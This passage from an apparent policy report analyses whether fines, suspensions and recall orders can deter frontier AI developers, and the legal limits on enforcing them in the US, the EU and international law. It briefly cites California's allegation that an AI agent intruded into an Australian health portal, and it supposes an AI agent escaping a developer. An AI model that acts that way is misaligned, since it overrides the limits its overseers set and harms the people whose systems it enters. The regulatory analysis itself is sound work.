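| EU fine based on 2025 turnover | 3% × $4.59 billion | $138 million | $41 million | Too small even if certain |
| EU fine based on estimated 2026 turnover | 3% × $50.2 billion | $1.51 billion | $452 million | 33% |
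| Daily penalty for a year | $250,000 × 365 | $91 million | $27 million | Too small even if certain |
| 18 days without any revenue | $11.56 billion / 91 × 18 | $2.29 billion | $686 million | 22% |

California's penalty could deter this release only if a court counted at least 1,667 separate violations.

The EU fine comes close, but only on the later turnover figure. Its ceiling depends on the previous year's turnover, so it lags behind a company growing this fast. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2025 at $2.545 billion, which leaves about $2.05 billion for the last quarter. Anthropic therefore took in about $35.3 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, nearly eight times the 2025 turnover that would set the ceiling for a fine imposed in 2026. If the Commission counts the year before its decision,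 as it does in competition cases, it could impose a fine about 11 times as large by waiting until 2027.

Under a ceiling based on turnover, two companies can also face very different fines for the same failure. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, describes the usual economic rule that the expected punishment should equal the damage, regardless of who caused it. He shows that this rule and "enough punishment to deter" are both special cases of a more general rule, and that the right punishment may be above or below the damage. Turnover is at best a rough guide to what a company gains from a violation, but it is a better guide than a fixed sum like California's.

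The Schatz-Warner bill caps the daily penalty at $250,000. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter, or $250,000 about every two minutes. A daily penalty works by making each further day of violation unprofitable. If the $500 million arrived evenly over a year, the developer would gain $1.37 million a day, and at a 30% chance of a sanction, the daily penalty would have to exceed $4.57 million.

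Several other American proposals fall short of that:

- New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would charge up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.
- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sets a minimum of $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* calls this enough "to bite even the sector's largest companies", which looks doubtful beside the 2026 revenue figures.
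- The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would allow $2 million a day, rising to $20 million for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Only the higher rate passes the test.

The table's figure for the 18-day suspension, which makes it look like the strongest deterrent, is an upper limit. The export order in June took two models offline, but Anthropic kept selling its others and presumably saved some computing costs. If a tenth of its revenue depended on the two models, it lost about $229 million. Its revenue rose 47% in the following quarter, so any lasting damage is hard to see. Still, a developer loses money as soon as a suspension begins, whereas it may not have to pay a fine until years later.

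### How likely a sanction is

The expected fine is the probability of conviction, *p*, multiplied by the fine, *f*, so halving *p* and doubling *f* leaves it unchanged. Becker saw problems with relying on a few enormous fines, even though they seem to give the same deterrence for less money, since investigators are expensive and fines are cheap to collect. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh, and offenders who like risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to a proportionally higher penalty. He cites two early studies of seven serious crimes across US states, which found that the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. Evidence about these crimes is an imperfect guide to AI companies, but a start-up founder who has bet everything on one model may also like risk.

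Nobody knows the value of *p* for an AI developer. In the EU, it depends partly on staffing. Soares reported in July that the AI Office had 34 people in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its safety team, and that the Commission had proposed 38 more posts. It also depends on politics. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". A high maximum fine deters little if developers think the Commission is afraid to impose it.

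### What the formula leaves out

A sanction can lose a company customers and investors as well as money. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that government restrictions could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the final outcome, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, so the warning alone is weak evidence. But press estimates cited by ABC Color valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion before its listing, and even at the lower figure, a 1% fall would cost shareholders $15 billion, about ten times the estimated EU penalty ceiling for 2027. This pressure is strongest when the finding of a violation is published, because customers and investors can then read what the company did.

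A fine on a company may not affect its managers at all, because an executive who earns a bonus for an early launch may have left by the time the shareholders pay. Personal liability addresses this. RAISE Act 2.0 would make a senior officer certify the company's filings, and a federal bill, H.R. 9925, would allow up to ten years in prison for wilfully violating an emergency order, according to PolicyRisk. *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1984) treats prison as a supplement for cases where even a fine equal to the offender's whole wealth is too small, because prison costs society far more than a fine does. For AI rules, prison also has the advantage that a company cannot take on the punishment for its manager.

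A company can also be too poor to pay a penalty, which economists call being judgment-proof. Suppose a start-up worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected harm is $500 million, but the owners can lose only the company's $1 billion value, so their expected loss is $10 million. They would save money, on average, by not buying a $20 million safeguard that removed the risk. Raising the fine above $1 billion would not change this, because the company could not pay the excess.

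*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers whether AI developers could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. It finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, but that many start-ups plausibly could not. Its mid-2025 figures for Anthropic, about $2 billion in annualised revenue and a $60 billion valuation, are out of date. Anthropic could probably raise $20 billion now, but investors might hesitate after a catastrophe, and the company has already committed to about $895 billion in future spending.

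The usual remedy is compulsory insurance. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes copying the nuclear industry's approach in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). A developer would be liable for a defined catastrophe without proof of fault, up to a cap well above what it could pay itself, and would have to insure against it. Insurers could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. But insurance can also make developers less careful, because somebody else pays for the damage, so the scheme depends on how well insurers monitor their customers.

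Trout came to think that the race for market share distorts developers' decisions at least as much as their inability to pay does. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. In Becker's terms, the race raises *Y*. If releasing first secured $5 billion in lasting business instead of $500 million, the penalty in the example would have to exceed $16.7 billion, more than any fine described here. An order to withdraw the model suits this case better because it takes away the developer's lead.

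A fine cannot revive the victims of an engineered disease, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt the company that owed the fine. Such harms have to be prevented. Under a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model that posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or severe injury to over 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. These thresholds are high, and Anthropic, which wrote them, would be regulated by the bill.

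A halt order still needs a penalty to enforce it. Even a penalty of $20 million a day is only 11% of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter, so a company could profit by defying an order that covered its main product. Deterring that would also require the threat of prison or a forced shutdown. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raises a different objection to the Kill Switch Act. He told Reason that mandatory standards can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the minimum and stop competing to do better. That is a drawback if most developers already exceed the minimum, but not if the worst ones fall below it.

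### Whether fines have changed conduct elsewhere

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers some evidence on whether large fines deter. Since May 2018 it has allowed fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) counted trackers, the software that records what visitors do online, at 294 web publishers over 32 months. It compared the change at publishers subject to the law with the change at those outside it (difference-in-differences), which removes trends common to both groups.

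Tracking grew both among publishers subject to the GDPR and in the control group, but it grew less under the GDPR. The law reduced the number of trackers by about four per publisher, or 14.79%, relative to the control group. It mostly reduced trackers that collect and share personal data, and had little effect on advertising trackers.

The true effect may have been larger. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that even sites aimed at people outside the EU reduced their connections to web technology companies. If the control group also changed its behaviour because of the law, comparing against it understates the law's effect. However, earlier studies cited by Miller and colleagues found that tracking fell for up to three months and then rebounded.

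These studies measure the effect of the whole law, including its consent rules, so they cannot isolate the threat of a fine. The closest test is the €50 million fine that France imposed on Google in January 2019. Miller (2025) reports in *Did EU Data Laws Really Rein in Online Tracking?* that the number of trackers fell afterwards and then rose again. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) examined visits to 1,104 websites around the same event and found a shift across the EU, with no distinct effect in France. It suggests that the publicity may have made enforcement more credible, but cautions that a single event cannot prove this. The sum was trivial for Google, so if the fine changed conduct, it was probably by raising other companies' estimate of *p*. The later rise in trackers suggests that one fine does not keep that estimate high for long.

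Most data protection authorities gave companies less reason to fear penalties. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, found fines ranging from €90 to €50 million and cites interviews in which British case officers said they preferred cooperation because they lacked resources. Many websites also protect only their EU visitors, according to Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*. An AI developer would find it harder to limit protection to EU users, because it cannot test a model properly for Europe alone, but it could keep the model out of Europe.

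An AI authority will probably detect a smaller share of violations than a regulator of trackers does, because anyone with the right software can see trackers but not a developer's test environment. The AI authority does have the advantage of watching only a handful of leading developers.

### Punishment and disclosure

Heavy penalties can lead companies to hide violations they discover. Suppose a developer discovers a violation that carries a $1 billion fine. If it reports the violation, it will certainly pay. If it stays silent, there is a 30% chance that the authority finds out, so staying silent would cost $300 million on average, $700 million less than reporting. With a $1 million fine, silence would save only $700,000 on average, and conscience or fear of a scandal might easily outweigh that.

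SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, but its $1 million maximum penalty for hiding an incident is far too small to deter concealment if disclosure exposes a company to a large claim under another law.

However, an authority can punish concealment more heavily than the violation itself. If it halved the $1 billion fine for companies that reported promptly, they would pay $500 million. Companies that stayed silent would have to pay more than that on average. With a 30% chance of discovery, that requires a total penalty above $1.67 billion, including at least $667 million for the concealment. Alternatively, if audits and whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery above 50%, halving the fine for prompt reporting would be enough without an extra penalty.

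The AI Office prefers to start with talks, while its critics want early penalties. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) suggests combining the two approaches by imposing high penalties on companies that break the law on purpose and giving information and advice to those that do not understand it.

Discounts for disclosure should depend on the same distinction. A company that checked its logs and found an accidental break-in could safely get 80% off a $1 billion fine. If the developer in the first example got the same discount, it could release its model early, report itself the next day, pay $200 million and keep $300 million of its $500 million profit.

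## Constitutional limits and enforcement across borders

A penalty large enough to deter a developer can still fail if a court finds that the government had no right to impose it, or if the developer is abroad and does not pay.

### The right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law", which limits federal agencies' power to fine companies without going to court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had used an in-house proceeding to impose a $300,000 penalty on a hedge fund manager and his firm for fraud. The Supreme Court held that they were entitled to a jury. It reasoned that a civil penalty punishes wrongdoing instead of restoring what someone lost, and that securities fraud closely resembles fraud at common law.

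On 4 June 2026 the Court voted eight to one to reject a similar challenge to a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) order that AT&T pay about $57 million for failing to protect customers' location data. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the FCC's orders survived because they do not bind anyone. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has to sue and prove the whole case again to a jury. In the meantime no interest accrues, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid order against the company.

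A federal AI regulator could follow the same model by investigating and announcing a penalty, then leaving the Justice Department to sue to collect it. The department could decline to sue, which would give it a veto over the regulator's cases. Daily penalties like those in the Schatz-Warner bill would be riskier, because if they kept growing until the trial, a developer could argue that the law punished it for insisting on a jury.

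Congress might be able to let an agency impose fines for breaches of purely technical duties without a jury trial. In *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), the Supreme Court let an agency fine employers for unsafe workplaces because the duty was new and had no common-law equivalent. A duty to test a model looks similar, while a false statement about test results looks more like common-law fraud. The Court read *Atlas Roofing* narrowly in *Jarkesy*, however, so it might not allow such fines even for testing duties. Export penalties imposed without a jury are more likely to survive a challenge, because the Court has long treated foreign commerce as an exception to the jury right.

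The Seventh Amendment right to a jury in civil cases does not apply in state courts. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), California's highest court held that companies have no right to a jury when the state seeks civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. A judge will therefore probably decide the claim for those penalties in California's case against OpenAI.

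### Code and models as speech

US courts have extended the First Amendment's protection of speech to some computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules treated it as a weapon and required a licence. A federal judge ruled in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State* (1996) that source code is speech and that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint (a restriction imposed before publication). An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

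Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They draw on the distinction between source code, which programmers read, and object code, which instructs a machine. Weights seem closer to object code because no human can read an argument in a list of billions of numbers.

Even if model weights were speech, the government could restrict them for what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine published a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The appeals court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against publishing it, because the law targeted the program's function and not its ideas. A ban on releasing weights that help people build biological weapons could rest on the same reasoning.

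Whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers is less settled. At an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to create.

They also expect courts to accept required government approval before release if it has proper safeguards. In the leading case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a state film censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof there. Commerce's order against Anthropic in June 2026 had none of these safeguards, so it would be hard to defend if a court decided that using Fable involved protected speech.

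### Forced disclosure

The First Amendment also limits laws that make companies publish information, and this is the more immediate threat to state AI laws. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
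- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising, is the most lenient. It covers commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial.

The result often depends on which test the judge chooses. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in California, applied strict scrutiny to two requirements in the state's laws and blocked both. One was for social media companies to report on how they moderated topics such as hate speech, and the other was for online services to assess the risks they posed to children.

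Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he treated the summary as commercial speech because it helps customers compare models. He applied intermediate scrutiny and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November, and Atkins's *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's argument. They had not ruled by early December.

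A Ninth Circuit decision from nine days before that hearing may matter more for SB 53. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the judges split two to one over California's climate disclosure laws. They let the state require large companies to report their own emissions, which are facts about their operations. But they found that mandatory reports on climate-related financial risk were probably unconstitutional because they call for predictive and subjective judgments, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) adds that the court thought California could have encouraged voluntary reports instead.

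SB 53 requires developers to disclose both facts about a product, such as a model's release date and intended uses, and forecasts, such as a summary of catastrophic risks. A developer could compare that summary to the climate risk reports. California would answer that the developer is only describing its own product and the tests it ran, which customers have good reason to care about. Confidential incident reports to Cal OES are probably safer from challenge, since Bernal distinguished disclosure to the public from reports to the government.

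If a court struck down the duty to publish a safety framework, transparency would suffer, and the attorney general might also have no promise left to enforce. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad victory for xAI could also affect the New York and Illinois laws.

### Fair notice

A government may not punish a company under a rule so vague that the company could not have known what was required. The FCC fined ABC and its affiliates nearly $1.24 million over about seven seconds of nudity in a police drama broadcast in 2003, but it did not announce its stricter policy on brief nudity and swearing until 2004. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set the penalties aside because the broadcasters lacked fair notice.

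A regulator would have the same problem if it penalised a developer under a test method or numerical limit adopted after the model's release. General words are easier to defend. xAI complained that AB 2013 does not define "dataset", but Bernal noted that the company used the word throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. The defence is also weak when a developer breaks its own safety framework, since the developer could have written the framework more clearly.

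EU law has a comparable principle of legal certainty, but the courts expect businesses to take legal advice. In *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (2005), pipe makers objected that the Commission had calculated their cartel fines under guidelines it adopted after the conduct. The Court of Justice held that the companies should have foreseen that the Commission might raise fines. EU courts would therefore probably reject a claim that the duty to ensure "adequate" cybersecurity is too vague.

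### Defence rights and proportionality in the EU

EU courts can cancel a fine because the Commission handled the case unfairly, even when the company may have broken the law. The Commission fined the chipmaker Qualcomm €997 million in 2018 over payments to Apple. In *Qualcomm v Commission* (2022), the General Court annulled the whole fine. The Commission had failed to keep proper records of meetings with other companies, which might have contained evidence in Qualcomm's favour. It had also narrowed its accusation without letting Qualcomm adapt its economic analysis.

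The AI Office could easily make the same mistakes. If it met with a hacked company and kept no notes, or changed which version of a model its accusations covered, the provider could rely on *Qualcomm*.

A sanction must also be proportionate. Under the test in *Fedesa* (1990), which upheld a ban on hormones in livestock, a measure must be suitable and necessary, and its disadvantages must not outweigh its aims. An authority with several suitable options must choose the least burdensome. A court should therefore annul an order to withdraw a model if a new filter would remove the risk just as well, though judges usually give authorities some latitude on technical questions.

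Hungary fined a traveller 60% of the cash he failed to declare at the border. In *Chmielewski* (2015), the Court of Justice found this excessive because the fine was only for failing to declare the money, not for any crime it might have come from. A provider could use this judgment against a very large fine for a late or incomplete answer, even though Article 101 sets the same maximum for that as for a safety violation.

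Proportionality protects a company less if it settles. In *Commission v Alrosa* (2010), the Court held that the Commission need not look for milder solutions than the commitments a company offers. A provider in a structured dialogue should therefore offer only commitments it is prepared to keep.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order directs federal officials but cannot itself cancel a state law. That takes a federal statute, a valid federal regulation or a conflict with the Constitution.

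CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that the task force planned to argue that state laws conflict with existing federal rules or unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The commerce argument became harder to make after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, and nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The Supreme Court upheld the ban, partly because it treated producers inside and outside California alike. SB 53 also treats AI developers the same whether they are inside or outside the state.

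The first major case concerned discrimination, not safety testing. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers of systems used in areas such as hiring and housing to reduce the risk of discrimination. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing that an AI model is protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April and argued that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had missed its March deadline for listing "onerous" state laws.

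Colorado agreed not to enforce its law against xAI for the time being, and on 14 May its governor signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled on the original. The state had already postponed the law once, so the lawsuits were not the only pressure. In Utah, a bill similar to SB 53 died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a February letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

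The table is current as of early December 2026. It draws mainly on two 2026 Broadband Breakfast articles, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*.

| Federal measure | Effect on state laws | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in a 2025 budget bill | Would have blocked state AI laws for ten years | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 |
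| Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits and loss of some broadband money | In force, but has produced no court ruling against a state AI law |
| FTC policy statement | Would treat laws like Colorado's original act as overridden where they conflict with federal rules | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Would block state laws for three years | House discussion draft from June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Would bar new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | One sponsor is rewriting it to spare stricter state laws |

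The original FRONTIER Act covers the core of SB 53, although the word "new" leaves room to argue that existing laws would survive. The bill would also preserve generally applicable law. California could therefore probably still have brought its case against OpenAI under it, because the two claims rest on general rules about unfair competition and public nuisance.

Representative Lori Trahan's revision would create a federal minimum that states could exceed. Someone would still have to decide which law is stricter. For example, New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would be stricter than a five-day federal one, but if the federal definition of an incident were broader, a company could argue that the federal law protected the public better.

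*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January, with 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They would need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto by Trump, so a bill that protects strict state laws still needs his signature or many Republican votes. Some Republicans share the states' concerns. Doug Fiefia, who sponsored the Utah bill, said of the proposed freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The technology industry wants one national standard because differing rules are expensive, especially for small companies.

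### Reaching a developer abroad

The AI Act covers foreign providers that serve the EU market, but a US court can hear a case against a foreign company only if the company has a sufficient link to the state. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the Ninth Circuit let a Californian sue a Canadian company that had allegedly put tracking software on his phone, even though the company treated customers everywhere the same way. A Chinese developer that runs a chatbot for Californians could probably be sued there on similar grounds, but one that only posts model weights on a public website would have a better defence.

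Article 54 of the AI Act requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before it offers a general-purpose model there. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the office why. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

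A representative makes a provider easier to contact but doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay a fine. Article 101 lets the Commission fine the provider, not its representative. In *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2021), an English court similarly held that a representative was not liable for the foreign company's violations of data protection law.

Fines are easier to collect from assets within the regulator's territory. Under the EU treaties, national authorities must enforce the Commission's fines like a domestic judgment, so they can seize bank accounts or money that European customers owe the provider. Brazil went further in 2024, after the social network X closed its local office and ignored court orders. The Supreme Court blocked X, froze the accounts of Starlink, a separate company also controlled by Elon Musk, and took about $3.3 million from the two companies to cover X's fines.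 Under this pressure, X appointed a representative and paid what it still owed, and the service returned after about five weeks. However, a company has reason to object when a court takes its money for another company's violation.

Authorities can also block access. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company claimed that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores. Such blocks stop most casual users, but people can get round them with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

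### Why foreign fines go unpaid

If a developer has no assets in the country that fined it, the authority has to ask a foreign court to enforce the fine, and the court will usually refuse. The US Supreme Court stated the rule in *The Antelope* (1825): "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". Punishment is an exercise of state power, and judges do not want to enforce another government's policies or decide which policies deserve support.

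*Huntington v. Attrill* (1892) limits the rule against enforcing foreign penal laws to laws that punish an offence against the public. A court may still enforce a foreign judgment that compensates a private victim. California's statute on foreign money judgments makes the same distinction by excluding fines and other penalties. A European hospital that won damages from an American developer might therefore collect them in California, but the European Commission could not collect a fine there.

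The dispute between European regulators and Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, shows how long a foreign company can resist penalties. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have imposed about €96 million in penalties on Clearview for collecting photos of people's faces from the internet. The company has no office in the EU and called the 2024 Dutch fine unenforceable. In response, the Dutch regulator considered whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. The largest AI developers could not ignore a fine so easily, because they have European offices and customers.

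### Recalling published weights

A model's weights are stored in ordinary computer files. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Users can compress each weight to half a byte, which shrinks the model to 35 gigabytes, small enough for a cheap memory stick. They can run their copy without an internet connection, so the developer cannot switch it off.

In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone leaked them through a file-sharing network about a week later. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not remove those on private computers. Searching for identical files can also miss altered copies, because compressing or retraining a model changes the file.

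A recall order can still reduce use. Authorities can tell hosting sites to remove the files and tell European companies to stop selling products based on the model. These measures affect businesses more than criminals, whose use of the model may be the reason for the recall. US export law offers little help after publication because it largely exempts software that is already widely available. Harvard Law Review links this exception to free-speech values. Testing and security duties are therefore much more useful before the weights are public.

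### Laws against obeying foreign sanctions

Some governments forbid companies to comply with other countries' sanctions. The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 bars European companies from following certain US measures, mainly on Cuba and Iran. It also stops EU courts from enforcing judgments based on those measures and lets companies recover damages from anyone whose application of the measures caused them losses.

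After the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, Telekom Deutschland cancelled its phone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli Iran. Its parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States and risked American penalties if Telekom Deutschland kept the customer, but EU law forbade the company to drop the bank to avoid those penalties.

In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the Court of Justice held that the EU's ban on complying with certain US sanctions applied even though no US authority had given Telekom a specific order. A company may cancel a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests it was obeying the sanctions, it must prove it had another motive. The Court also told the German judges to consider proportionality, including Telekom's possible losses and its failure to ask the Commission for an exemption.

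The statute's list does not include US export controls on AI, so the statute does not stop a European company from obeying them. Adding the controls to the list would not have restored European customers' access to Fable in June, because the EU could not have forced Anthropic to break US law in the United States.

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 bars anyone from carrying out or helping with discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or organisations, and it allows victims to sue. In May 2025, after the US government warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere could violate US export rules, China's commerce ministry said that companies enforcing the warning might break this law. A multinational cloud company with offices in both countries could therefore face penalties whether it followed the warning or ignored it.

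China's Data Security Law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If the AI Office counts as such a body, a Chinese provider asked for its test logs might have to choose between a fine in Europe and punishment in China. US courts do not automatically excuse a company from producing evidence because a foreign law forbids it. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a French law against handing over documents did not prevent an American court from ordering two French aircraft makers to produce them.

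## How treaties punish states that break technical rules

A government that cannot collect a fine from a foreign developer may try to hold the developer's home country responsible. *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out the general rules for doing so in 59 articles written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them, but courts treat most of them as a statement of existing law.

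### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

A state is responsible for everything its own organs do, from the army to a provincial government, but not normally for what private companies do. Under Article 8, the conduct of a company, even a state-owned one, counts as the state's only if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, interprets "control" strictly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it held that the United States had broken international law by arming and training the contra rebels. But it held that the rebels' own abuses were not American acts, because the United States had not had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses happened. An international criminal tribunal later preferred a looser test of "overall control", but the ICJ kept its own test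 in 2007.

California alleges that an AI agent got into the Australian health statistics portal. If OpenAI was running its own test at the time, the intrusion was not an act of the United States, even though the company sells to the US government. It might have been one if the Pentagon had ordered the test.

A state can be liable for failing to prevent harm even if the people who caused it were not acting for the state. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the ICJ found no proof that they were initially acting for Iran, but it held that Iran had broken its duty to protect the embassy. Once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the occupation and kept the hostages as a matter of policy, Iran became responsible for the militants' conduct as well.

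This second kind of liability requires a duty to prevent the harm. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the ICJ held that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Treaties can add more specific duties. In 2011 an international tribunal advised that a state sponsoring a deep-sea mining company must pass suitable laws and supervise the company, but does not have to pay for damage the company causes if it has done both. By analogy, a state that enforced a reasonable testing law would probably not be liable for damage caused by an AI agent that escaped from one developer. A state that knew about repeated attacks and did nothing would have a weaker defence, although no court has decided such a case.

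### What countermeasures are allowed

A state injured by another's breach may take countermeasures, such as suspending a promise to share technology. Countermeasures must aim to make the other state comply, not to punish it. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, unless the matter is urgent. Where possible, it must choose steps it can reverse, and it must stop them once the other state complies. It may not use force or violate fundamental human rights.

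The response must also be proportionate to the injury. When Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the water from a shared stretch of the river to its own power plant. The ICJ accepted in 1997 that Hungary had broken the treaty, but found the diversion disproportionate and therefore unlawful. A state that takes countermeasures acts on its own judgment and always risks a court later finding them unlawful.

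When a breach endangers everyone, it can be unclear which states are injured. The articles treat every party as injured if the breach radically changes the position of all the others, and disarmament treaties are the usual example. For other obligations owed to the whole world, the Commission left open whether uninjured states may take countermeasures. None of these limits apply to unfriendly but lawful acts, such as cutting voluntary aid.

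### The nuclear inspectors' finding against Iran

Some treaties replace this self-help with a procedure. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons bars most countries from having nuclear weapons. Each of these countries must sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), declare its nuclear material and let inspectors verify the declaration.

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the 35-country Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must tell the country to correct it and must also report it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The agency's own penalties are mild. The Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for equipment back, and the members can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote.

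The Board made a finding against Iran on 12 June 2025. The resolution, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), lists the evidence:

- Inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites.
- The agency had concluded that three such sites belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s.
- Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at one of them, Turquzabad, until 2018, and the agency did not know where it had gone.
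- Some uranium from experiments in 1995–2000 was still missing from the accounts.
- Iran had cleaned up locations and given explanations that the agency did not find credible.

The Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate was itself non-compliance. This evidence did not prove that Iran was building a bomb, and the Board did not claim that it did. The Board also relied on Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which applies when the agency "is not able to verify" that no material has gone to weapons. In effect, the inspected country has to prove that none has. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a provider's refusal to give access would not prove a safety violation.

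The Statute sets no standard of proof. It refers only to non-compliance that the Board "finds to have occurred", and the Board decides by a simple majority of those voting. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reports that 19 countries voted for the finding against Iran, three voted against and 11 abstained. Barely more than half of the Board therefore supported it.

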